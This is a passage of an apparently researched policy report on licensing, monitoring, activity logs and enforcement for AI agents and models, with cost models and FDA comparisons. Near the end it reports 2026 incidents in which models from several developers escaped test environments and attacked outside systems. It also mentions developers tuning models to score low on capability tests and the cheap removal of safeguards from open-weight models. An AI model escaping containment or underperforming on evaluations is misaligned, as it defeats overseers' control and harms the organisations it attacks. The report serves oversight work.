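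An identifier shows who was involved but not whether the action was right. A welfare agent's refusal letter could have a valid identifier and still be based on the wrong income.

### Real-time monitoring and activity logs

In *real-time monitoring*, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block an action or hold it until a person confirms it. Chan and colleagues think this works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools. The software can also compare agents, for instance to check whether several are raising prices together.

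The host runs the monitor and sees its alerts. It doesn't need to keep records of everything else, just as a chat filter can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation. That is better for privacy, but a regulator learns nothing from the monitor unless the licence requires the host to report the alerts. Monitoring also misses harm that builds up slowly, such as bias in a hiring agent's rejections.

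Activity logs help with slow harms if companies keep them long enough. The host can record everything the agent received and did, while an outside service can record only its own dealings with the agent. If an agent booked a holiday, the airline's log would show the ticket, and the host's log could also show the user's instructions and the flights the agent rejected. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents, unlike human workers, to produce detailed records automatically.

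*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a log that is hard to alter. Each entry records the agent, model, time and tool, along with a *hash* of the information the agent sent to the tool. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change. The entries form a chain, so anyone who checks it can detect a later edit or a deletion from the middle. But the chain doesn't show actions that never reached the logging system. Each organisation keeps its own log, so an investigator may need several logs to follow one task.

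### Agents on a deployer's own machines

A bank or public agency can download an open-weight model and run an agent on its own computers, with no hosting company involved. The deployer then controls all three measures and can leave off the identifier, ignore the monitor's alerts or switch off the log.

Chan and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, that cloud providers could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to prove they have these measures in place. Another partial remedy they suggest is for outside services to refuse requests from agents without identifiers, though an agent might get round this by using a website as a person would. Neither remedy helps if a public agency's agent runs on the agency's hardware, reads only the agency's files and writes only to the agency's database. No outsider then has a record of what the agent did, so the regulator has to rely on licence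 conditions and inspections.

Even the deployer may lose track of its agents. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that people often let agents use their own passwords and accounts. The records may then list an agent's actions under the employee's name. The post adds that agents on employees' computers are hard to keep in a central register.

### What exists in 2026

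Companies published little about their agents before anyone required it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Most did not identify themselves as AI by default to users or other people. The researchers looked for 240 pieces of safety information and found nothing public for 135 of them. Some companies may have had safeguards they didn't publish, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

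Several groups are now building the technical parts. The Agent Name Service links an agent to a web domain and a public log of registrations, though its specifications are still drafts (Agent Name Service, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*). Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform controls what agents can access and offers optional hardware-based monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

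NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on agent identity and tamper-proof logging in February 2026, and received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). But the planned project covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which a regulator would find hardest to identify. The US government also had no unified system for identifying its own agents across agencies, according to an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

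China has gone further. In June it published a national standard for connecting agents, which includes a unified identity system, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). It has also built a national identity service, which it planned to launch between July and September. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for organisations that run the service, explain in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* how it divides the information. The police ministry knows who a person is but not which agents are theirs, while the State Information Center can link an agent to a pseudonym but not to a name. A legal authority needs information from both to identify the person behind an agent.

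This hides users' identities from shops and other private companies but gives much less protection against the state. He and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. The link may also lead to the wrong person if somebody registers an agent on someone else's behalf.

Neither these systems nor registration shows a regulator whether an agent's decisions are right. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's database records a system and its provider but isn't linked to what the system does when it runs, and that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk list. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the full process by which people and agents delegate tasks.

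### Licences and checks for users

A licence could also require companies to find out who their customers are, as banks do. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's proposal for Britain, includes these know-your-customer checks in a licence for large data centres, defined as those that can perform more than 10^17 computing operations a second. The regulator could then trace who rented the computers, but it would need other information to learn what the customers ran on them.

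ControlAI also proposes an "application licence" for developers who build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if a product didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. Ordinary users wouldn't need this licence, so the regulator might know about a product but not about a hospital that bought it.

One proposal for an "AI driver's licence" would require users themselves to take a short online course and an exam before using high-risk systems, and would require companies to check their licences. This might prevent some careless mistakes, but the regulator would learn only who had passed, and a criminal could pass as easily as anyone else. A driving licence is more useful for enforcement because police can see cars on the road and read their number plates. An AI licence would need something similar, such as a user number in the activity log.

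AI companies already restrict some capabilities, such as advanced help with cybersecurity, to customers they have vetted and approved. These programmes could produce better information than an exam, because the company can compare a customer's stated purpose with what the customer later does. But the company chooses the criteria and has a commercial reason to admit customers. A licence could require the company to report how many people applied, how many it refused and how many later lost access, and to let the regulator inspect a sample of the approvals.

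### Authorisation scores

Some researchers want computers to be able to check a licence. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes scoring each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk (*R*), alignment with human goals and rules (*A*), effects on third parties (*E*), human control (*C*) and auditability (*T*). The system gets approval if

min(*R*, *A*, *E*, *C*, *T*) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that depends on the country and the type of use. If the threshold were 70 and the scores were 85, 80, 75, 90 and 60, the system would fail because of its auditability, however well it did on everything else. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

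An approved system would get a signed digital certificate listing its permitted use, conditions and expiry date. A hospital's computer could check the certificate before running the system, and an insurer could refuse to cover a system without one. If the regulator withdrew the certificate, anyone who checked it would know immediately.

The formula's risk scale is backwards. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a system that scored 90 would pass and one that scored 10 would fail. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Reversing both scales would fix this, but qualities like alignment would still be hard to quantify. Saparning reports no trial of the method, so there is no evidence that two assessors would give the same system similar scores.

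The proposal would also store a hash of every test report to expose fake audits. A hash can show that somebody changed a report later, but not that the report was false from the start. The certificate seems more useful than the scores, and a regulator could issue one after an ordinary review.

### A model licence for welfare decisions

Suppose a public agency wants an AI agent to decide 200,000 new claims for housing support each year. The agent will run on the agency's own computers, using a model from an outside supplier. A licence might contain the following clauses, with numbers that are starting points a regulator would need to adjust.

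1. **Holder.** The agency holds the licence. Its contract must require the supplier to answer the regulator's questions about the model.
2. **Scope.** The agent may decide new claims for housing support. It may not stop existing payments or accuse anyone of fraud.
3. **Supervised start.** An official reviews each of the first 1,000 decisions before it takes effect. The agency may reduce these reviews only with the regulator's consent.
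4. **Versions.** The licence names the version of the model, its instructions and its connected tools. Changing any of them, including by retraining the model, requires new tests with questions that the regulator writes and keeps secret. The regulator decides whether supervised review must resume.
5. **Identifier.** Every decision letter and payment record shows the agent's identifier, its version and a case number.
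6. **Log.** The agent records the evidence it used, the rule it applied, its decision and any later change by an official. The agency sends the regulator a hash of the log every day. It keeps the log and a working copy of each version for five years.
7. **Monthly report.** The agency reports how many claims the agent approved and refused, how many decisions officials changed, and how many claimants appealed and won.
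8. **Automatic limits.** Monitoring software sends a claim to an official if documents are missing or contradict each other. It pauses the agent if the refusal rate rises by more than a fifth in a week.
9. **Incidents.** The agency reports within three days any fault that affected more than ten claimants or left someone unable to pay rent. This applies even if the agent worked as designed.
10. **Inspection.** The regulator may choose any records, see the original files and run old versions of the agent.
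11. **Sanctions.** The regulator may limit the agent to approving claims, restore full human review or suspend the licence. The agency must keep enough trained staff to take over.

Clause 4 closes the gap that Utah's agreement with Doctronic left for new versions. The daily hash in clause 6 would stop the agency from quietly rewriting old entries or removing recent ones. Clause 9 would cover discrimination by an agent that was working as intended, which the New York bill might miss.

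Appeals are a useful outside check, but many people who are wrongly refused won't appeal. The regulator therefore also needs to examine decisions that nobody has challenged.

### How many decisions to check

If one record in 1,000 shows a breach of the licence, an inspector who reads 3,000 random records will find at least one breach with a probability of

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

If the inspector finds no breaches in the sample, they probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 records. But the sample is much less useful for detecting very rare breaches. If one record in 10,000 shows a breach, the inspector has only about a 26% chance of finding any.

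The calculation assumes that the log is complete and that the inspector recognises every breach. If half the breaches were missing from the log, the chance of finding one would fall from 95% to about 78%. If they were all missing, the inspector would find none, however large the sample. A hash can't reveal breaches that were never logged, because it covers only what entered the log. The regulator could compare the log with records the agent doesn't control, such as payments, decision letters and appeals. A refusal letter with no matching log entry would show that the log was incomplete.

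Reading 3,000 records at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, more than half a year's work for one official. The regulator can reduce this work by concentrating on the decisions most likely to cause harm. Suppose the agency refuses 20,000 of its 200,000 claims, and 200 of those refusals are unlawful. That is one in 1,000 of all claims but one in 100 refusals, so a random sample of 300 refusals would also give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The regulator should still check some approvals, because people who were approved but got too little money won't appear in a sample of refusals.

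### Privacy and trade secrets

A welfare agent's log could reveal claimants' illnesses, debts and family problems. Keeping it for five years would help an investigation into discrimination, but it would also leave more data for thieves to steal or officials to misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in many parts of their lives, information about the agents will be close to information about the people themselves.

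They suggest giving regulators only the detail each task needs. For the welfare agent, the regulator could receive monthly totals, inspect records without names, and see a claimant's identity only if it gave a good reason. An independent official could approve those requests. Removing names isn't always enough, since neighbours might recognise a claimant in a small town from an unusual illness. Leaving the full log with the agency, which already has the claimants' files, would therefore be safer than building a second collection at the regulator.

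The log can store a hash of a medical certificate instead of a copy. An inspector can later use the hash to confirm that the certificate in the claim file is the one the agent read, but only if the agency also keeps the certificate.

An inspector can usually do without copies of the model's weights or the supplier's instructions to the agent, which the supplier might object to exposing because they are trade secrets. To test whether the agent treats disabled claimants worse, for example, the inspector could run the right version on the agency's computers with invented claims that differ only in whether the claimant is disabled. The regulator would need more access if it suspected that the supplier had hidden a fault in the model.

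Some business customers pay for AI services that keep no logs of what they type. A logging condition would remove that option for licensed uses. Requiring logs seems justified for welfare decisions, because a person who loses housing support needs a record to challenge the decision. It is much harder to justify for a personal assistant that reads its user's email, because the log would contain most of the user's private life and the user may be the only person affected by a mistake.

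## What licensing costs, and who bears it

Companies have to run tests and prepare paperwork to get a licence, and the regulator has to pay staff to review them. The public waits longer for useful systems, and if small companies decide not to apply, customers lose the benefit of competition. Nobody has measured all four burdens for AI, so the best evidence comes from drugs, medical devices and licensed occupations.

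### What applicants pay

Medical devices allow a rough comparison of the costs of licensing and registration. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites average costs of about $24 million for the FDA's 510(k) clearance and $75 million for premarket approval, while the maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its facility. The two averages come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, that reported their own spending. Some of the money presumably paid for tests that a careful company would have run anyway, so the licence itself probably cost less.

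The regulator's fee is usually a small part of the total cost. The FDA charged $2,374,200 to review a new drug in 2016, up from $100,000 in 1993, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article for emergency doctors. A study cited by Guha and colleagues put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million, about 400 times the 2016 fee, though this includes the research behind the drug.

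AI companies should usually pay much less, because they can run many of their tests on computers instead of patients. The European Commission estimated that self-assessment under the AI Act would cost thousands of euros per system, not including quality management. The cost would still be harder on small companies, which have fewer customers to spread it across.

### Faster drug reviews

The FDA's median review time fell from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to 10.1 months in 2018, according to MPR News' *FDA approves drugs faster than ever but relies on weaker evidence* (2020). The earlier figure includes priority applications, which the FDA handles faster, but the later one covers only standard applications, so review times for standard drugs probably fell even more. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that the median fell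 from 26.6 months before a 1992 law on fees to 9.9 months in the latest period.

That law let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. Fees rose from $29 million in 1993 to $908 million in 2018, when they paid for about 80% of reviewers' salaries. Jonathan Darrow, who led the research that MPR News reported, worried that the FDA might have come to see the industry, rather than patients, as its main client.

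The evidence behind approvals also became weaker. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020) reports that 80.6% of new approvals in 1995–1997 rested on at least two pivotal trials, the main studies of whether a drug works, compared with 52.8% in 2015–2017. The median number of patients hardly changed, so the FDA mostly gave up having results repeated in a second trial. The fees also paid for more staff, which makes it hard to tell how much of the extra speed came from requiring less evidence.

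Faster reviews did little to shorten the total wait. Drugs still took about eight years from the start of authorised clinical testing to approval, because trials take up most of that time.

Drug licensing is an imperfect guide to what licensing AI would cost. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, and doctors may prescribe it for decades. If a new AI model will be out of date in 20 months, a ten-month review takes up half its useful life. Tests of AI can be much quicker than clinical trials, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test for. The developer may also have to seek approval again every few months as it updates the model.

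### A hypothetical licensing office

If a regulator must approve 10,000 deployments in its first year and each application takes 40 hours to review, the reviews will take 400,000 hours. If each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs 250 reviewers. If every system also has four updates a year and each takes ten hours to review, the office needs 500.

Reviewing updates soon takes up most of the staff's time. If another 10,000 systems arrive each year and the old ones stay in use, the office will need 1,000 reviewers in its third year, 750 of them for updates. Guha and colleagues doubt that the US government could easily hire and keep enough technical experts, even if it had the money.

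The regulator could reduce the work in several ways, but each would leave it knowing less:

| Approach | Assumption | Reviewers in the first year | What the regulator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| License every deployment | As above | 500 | Nothing |
| Size threshold | Only 1,500 deployments are large enough to need a licence | 75 | Any view of the other 8,500, unless they must register |
| Class licences | 6,000 deployments fit 30 standard classes; each class takes 400 hours to define, and each user's notice takes 30 minutes to check | 209 | Test results for each system in a class |
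| Pre-approved changes | Reviewing a plan takes five extra hours, and the plan covers three of the four updates | 344 | A look at most new versions before release |

Licensing only developers above a certain size saves the most work, but Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a threshold based on existing users would have missed it.

A class licence is a general permit for one kind of use, such as software that sorts a council's incoming post. The regulator learns from users' notices who uses the software, but not how well it works. Pre-approved changes, which the FDA already allows for medical AI, seem to lose the least information, because the regulator can still ask for the test results later.

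### When the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers compared medical device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it hadn't, to measure how approval affects competition. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, the number of new companies entering the market rose by 600%. The least experienced companies increased their submissions by about 850%, a figure that is so large partly because they started from a low base. The most experienced companies increased theirs by about 50%. Strict approval had evidently kept out many companies that were unfamiliar with it.

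Moving medical devices from Class II to the less regulated Class I increased new entrants by 72%. Prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Patients and insurers had therefore been paying part of the cost of licensing.

More surprisingly, the move to Class I also seems to have made devices safer. Hospitalisations linked to them were 61–71% lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected. Companies may have had more reason to prevent injuries because they could no longer use FDA clearance as a defence in court. The gains were concentrated among large companies, which can't escape damages as easily by going bankrupt. The move from Class III to Class II had no consistent effect on safety, although one estimate suggested an increase in hospitalisations.

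In September 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, argued that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's strict liability rules apply from 9 December. Rogers' findings support Sacks's argument for products whose victims know what injured them and can sue a company that is able to pay. They support it less for a hiring program, because a rejected applicant may never know that the program was at fault.

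The FDA also chose devices that it already understood fairly well. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes safety worse unless that type has been in use for about 30 years. For a move to Class I, the estimate is 63 years. Chatbots based on large language models have been widely available for about four years.

Strict testing can also help buyers. For heart stents, the FDA required a large randomised trial, while European approval often needed only laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group, as the researchers explain on the LSE blog. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found patterns consistent with the American trials producing valuable information, but the testing also raised the cost of entering the market and delayed new products. A hospital choosing an AI system could benefit in the same way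 if the regulator published the test results.

### Licensed occupations

Licensing an occupation often raises prices without a matching gain in quality. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, but only enough to offset 80% of the price increase. Overall, licensing reduced the value that these occupations created for workers and customers by about 12%. The estimate is weak evidence about jobs that every state licenses, such as surgery, where the benefits may be greater.

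Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, examined an online platform where customers hire service providers. Where licensing was stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers didn't give higher ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again. Ratings can miss faults that customers don't notice, so the study can't rule out a gain in safety.

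American states and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, so researchers could compare places with and without these laws. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%. *Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2023) linked birth under such a law to 2.5% lower cumulative mortality decades later.

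The midwifery laws introduced a basic standard for work in which mistakes could be fatal. The platform study measured the effect of making requirements stricter, and Guha and colleagues cite other evidence that each further tightening improves quality less. For AI, a short test for the most dangerous faults may therefore be worth more than the many application requirements later added to it.

### Do large AI companies want licences?

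Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023 led critics to suspect that large AI companies wanted protection from competitors. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that a licence would be "an insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many newcomers. In October 2026 Sacks made a related complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, which doesn't require a licence but would treat models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier models. He said this threshold would eventually cover many start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

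But large companies have often lobbied for weaker rules. OpenAI pressed the EU not to classify its GPT models as high-risk, according to *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on LessWrong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, whose main worry was that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none.

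The companies also disagree. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation, including a government power to block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

The evidence that licensing protects established companies is stronger than the evidence that they want it for that reason. Rogers' results suggest that a costly approval process would favour experienced AI companies even if they all opposed it. The regulator could reduce this advantage by charging small applicants less, or by subsidising them from larger companies' fees, an option Salvador discusses in *Certified Safe*.

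Fewer competitors can also mean less information about AI systems. Guha and colleagues note that much of what the public knows about large models comes from researchers and open-source developers. If a licence discouraged them from building and testing models, the regulator would lose people who are often the first to find faults.

### Getting the information more cheaply

Suppose the regulator only required companies to register the same 10,000 deployments and report incidents. It might spend an hour a year on each entry, including updates, or 10,000 hours. If it received 1,000 incident reports and spent 20 hours on each, that would add 20,000 hours. It could also inspect 500 randomly chosen systems for 40 hours each, which would add another 20,000. The total is 50,000 hours, enough work for about 31 reviewers instead of 500.

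The cheaper scheme is nearly as good for learning about the market as a whole. If inspectors found serious faults in 10% of the 500 systems they inspected, the true share among registered systems would probably be between 7% and 13%. Registration may also make companies more careful. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. They also suggest that developers could register their tests in advance, which would make it harder to hide a bad result.

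The cheaper scheme is much worse at finding one particular dangerous system. Inspectors would have only a 5% chance of examining it in a given year, and if nobody reported an incident, the regulator might never look at it. Even if inspectors found it, people would already be using it.

Whether licensing is worth the extra money depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose each review costs the regulator $5,000 and the applicant $45,000, and delays the system by three months. If the system is worth $20,000 a month to its users, the delay costs them $60,000, which brings the total cost per review to $110,000. If one system in 100 is seriously harmful and reviewers catch half of those, they must review 200 systems, at a cost of $22 million, to stop one harmful system. Licensing is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful system would typically do more than $22 million in damage before an incident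 report or an inspection exposed it.

Software that sorts post is very unlikely to do that much damage, but a system that controls part of an electricity network could. Delay makes up more than half the cost in this example, so the regulator might reduce the cost more by deciding quickly than by shortening its forms.

The extra cost of licensing is easiest to justify when harm would come too fast for incident reports to help, or when nobody could undo it, as with the release of a dangerous open-weight model. To justify the cost, testing before use must also have a reasonable chance of finding the danger. For a program that ranks job applicants, registration with compulsory logs and random inspections may be better value, because discrimination often becomes clear only after it has ranked many people. A regulator can start with a licence and switch to registration once it understands how a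 type of system fails, as the FDA does when it moves a device to a lower class.

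## Enforcement: unlicensed use, evasion and false reports

A licensing scheme informs the regulator only about organisations that apply for a licence and report honestly. The regulator needs other ways to find the rest, and the penalties have to leave organisations worse off if they hide than if they comply.

### The Stanford critique

Guha and colleagues consider AI licensing "particularly susceptible to evasion". A licence needs a measurable trigger, and companies can design around it. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, for example, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer could similarly adjust a model to score low on a test for dangerous abilities without removing those abilities.

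The trigger may also miss the source of the danger. In 2023 some proposals for licensing chatbots cited fears that chatbots would help amateurs make biological weapons. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots of the time, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more good. Today's models are far more capable, so the comparison is out of date, but a regulator should still ask whether AI is the easiest part of a dangerous activity to control.

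Licensing is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no fixed use to test. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* likewise concludes that FDA-style approval would suit frontier models poorly if lawmakers applied it too simply.

Many updates fix faults, so requiring approval for every update would keep faulty versions in use while developers wait. But if few updates need approval, the licence will soon describe a version that is no longer in use.

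The regulator's few experts could also face many applications. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 120,000 in 2023. If only 1% of those models had needed a licence, that site alone would have produced more than 1,200 applications.

The critique's strongest evidence comes from clinical trials, whose sponsors must record their results in a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, although late reports could cost thousands of dollars a day. Officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health avoided punishing anyone, even though they knew who the sponsors were and could easily check the deadlines. With AI, identifying who must report and checking whether they had done so would often be impossible. Guha and colleagues use the example against registration, but it applies equally to the reports that a licence requires.

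A policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), favors reports of harm and outside audits under government oversight. These would let officials learn about risks without a huge increase in staff. But companies that ignore a duty to report trial results may also ignore a duty to report harm, so this alternative needs enforcement too.

### Can a government stop unlicensed development?

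In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against allowing only licensed companies to build the most advanced models. They argued that malicious developers would train models without a licence, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and that this monitoring would have to cover ever smaller projects as training became cheaper.

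Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $10 million after a little over four years. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most.

They also thought it would make some risks worse by leaving fewer models in use. A security flaw in one model could affect thousands of apps, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's hiring program might face the same program at every other employer. They wanted many companies, academics and charities to build and test models instead.

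Events have supported the first part of this argument. In September 2026 an American developer reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Mythos Preview was an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model is open-weight, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. An American licensing requirement could have kept Mythos Preview off the market but would have had little effect on Zhipu.

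The same congressional report says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. A licence could require stricter checks on customers, which might have slowed these developers down.

The argument for openness looks weaker than it did in 2023. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool and a model from DeepSeek. Defenders can use open tools too, so this case doesn't settle whether openness does more harm than good.

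Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is also weaker against licences for particular uses, because cheaper training doesn't make a robotaxi or a hospital harder to find. But it does make it easier for a hospital to run a model without regulators knowing.

### Deployers who never apply

Some organisations will fail to apply for a licence because they don't realise the law covers them. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that developers of ordinary data-analysis and decision-support software were struggling to tell whether their products counted as AI under the EU's AI Act. Official guidelines had not settled the matter. Anything built on a large language model almost certainly counts, but the organisation still has to notice that it is using such a model for a high-risk purpose.

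A company can break a licensing law without anyone deciding to. Suppose the law requires a licence for AI that ranks job applicants, and a manager at a company with 40 employees pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. The company has never bought a hiring program, and its directors may not know what the manager is doing. The chatbot's developer has millions of customers and no particular reason to look at this one.

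To estimate unlicensed use, the regulator would need to take a random sample of companies from a list other than its own list of licence holders, such as the tax register, and ask them which AI systems they use. If 60 out of 400 employers admitted to using an unlicensed hiring system, the true share would probably be between 11% and 19%, or higher if some employers lied. The regulator could use the results to judge how large the problem was and which industries to inspect first.

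### Open-weight models on private servers

In April 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. In November the committees reported that the models were already widely used and that much of this use was hard to track.

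Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, a count that may leave out cheaper ones.

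Neither company had paid the Chinese developers or signed a commercial agreement with them, so a regulator looking for contracts or payments would have found none. A company can also rename a model and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from, so the next user may not know either.

None of this required a licence, and customer service wouldn't count as high-risk under most proposals. But a hospital could download a model in the same way and use it to decide which patients to treat first. The committees found this out by choosing three companies and questioning them. A licensing authority would have to do the same with hospitals, since the model's developer may not know who has downloaded it.

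Enforcement is harder when an unlicensed model is discovered late. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing such models could take years and cost taxpayers billions. A regulator that finds an unlicensed model deep inside a hospital's software may hesitate to switch it off, and other hospitals will notice if it does.

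### Services hosted abroad

A country can apply its law to companies abroad. The AI Act, for example, applies to some companies outside the EU if people inside it use their systems' output, as Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The rule is easier to enforce against a company with European offices and customers than against a small one with neither. If the small company ignores a fine, the regulator can ask internet providers to block its website or banks to stop payments, but it can't inspect the servers or read the logs unless the other country helps.

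Guha and colleagues expect strict domestic licensing to create demand for unlicensed services from abroad. They point to export controls, where governments found software so hard to track that they focused on hardware.

Licensing the deployer closes much of this gap. If a recruitment agency in Lisbon sends applications to a ranking service in another country, the Portuguese authorities can still inspect the agency. They can require it to keep its own log and to use only services that agree to answer a regulator's questions. This doesn't help when a private person consults an unlicensed foreign chatbot about an illness, because there is no organisation in the country to license.

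### Use inside a company before release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

A licence that a developer needs only for release could have missed at least the OpenAI case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the model with the broadest confirmed role in that case was a research model the company used only internally. Internal use can also last for months, as it did with GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff could use six months before the public.

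The European Commission has treated the incidents as a matter for the AI Act. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, its AI Office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient.

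In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported a dispute over whether the Act covers such tests. The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers think these provisions put the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

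The Commission says developers of advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that there was no clear consensus, and described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market or into service.

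The "sole purpose" exemption looks hard to claim for a model that also writes a company's everyday software. The testing exemption is a bigger obstacle to enforcement, because the incidents happened during tests. The Commission may have to argue that a test is no longer just a test once the model is inside somebody else's computers, or that the companies' general duty to assess risks covers their research. Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal use an open question.

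The uncertainty extends to incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a software library site.

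Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by requiring a licence for development, as the Ban Superintelligence Act would. They would need to attach conditions to the company as well as the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer facing a ban on one model can say it has shut that model down and moved to another. A condition that cut off internet access during tests would apply to both models.

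### When does compliance pay?

A company that cares only about money will comply with a licence if

*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches it breaking the rules, *F* is the fine, *L* is the value of the licence it would lose, and *C* is the cost of complying.

Suppose the chance of detection is 5%, the fine is $5 million, the licence is worth $10 million and compliance costs $500,000. The fine alone has an expected cost of 5% of $5 million, or $250,000, so breaking the rules is cheaper than complying. If the regulator also revokes the licence, the expected cost rises to 5% of $15 million, or $750,000, and complying becomes cheaper.

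An operator that never applied has no licence to lose, so *L* is zero. It is also harder to find, because the regulator doesn't have its name or address. The table shows how much this matters when compliance costs $500,000:

| Operator | Chance of detection | Fine | Licence at risk | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed, facing only a fine | 5% | $5 million | None | $250,000 | Break the rules |
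| Licensed, facing a fine and revocation | 5% | $5 million | $10 million | $750,000 | Comply |
| Unlicensed, as easy to find | 5% | $5 million | None | $250,000 | Stay unlicensed |
| Unlicensed, harder to find | 1% | $5 million | None | $50,000 | Stay unlicensed |

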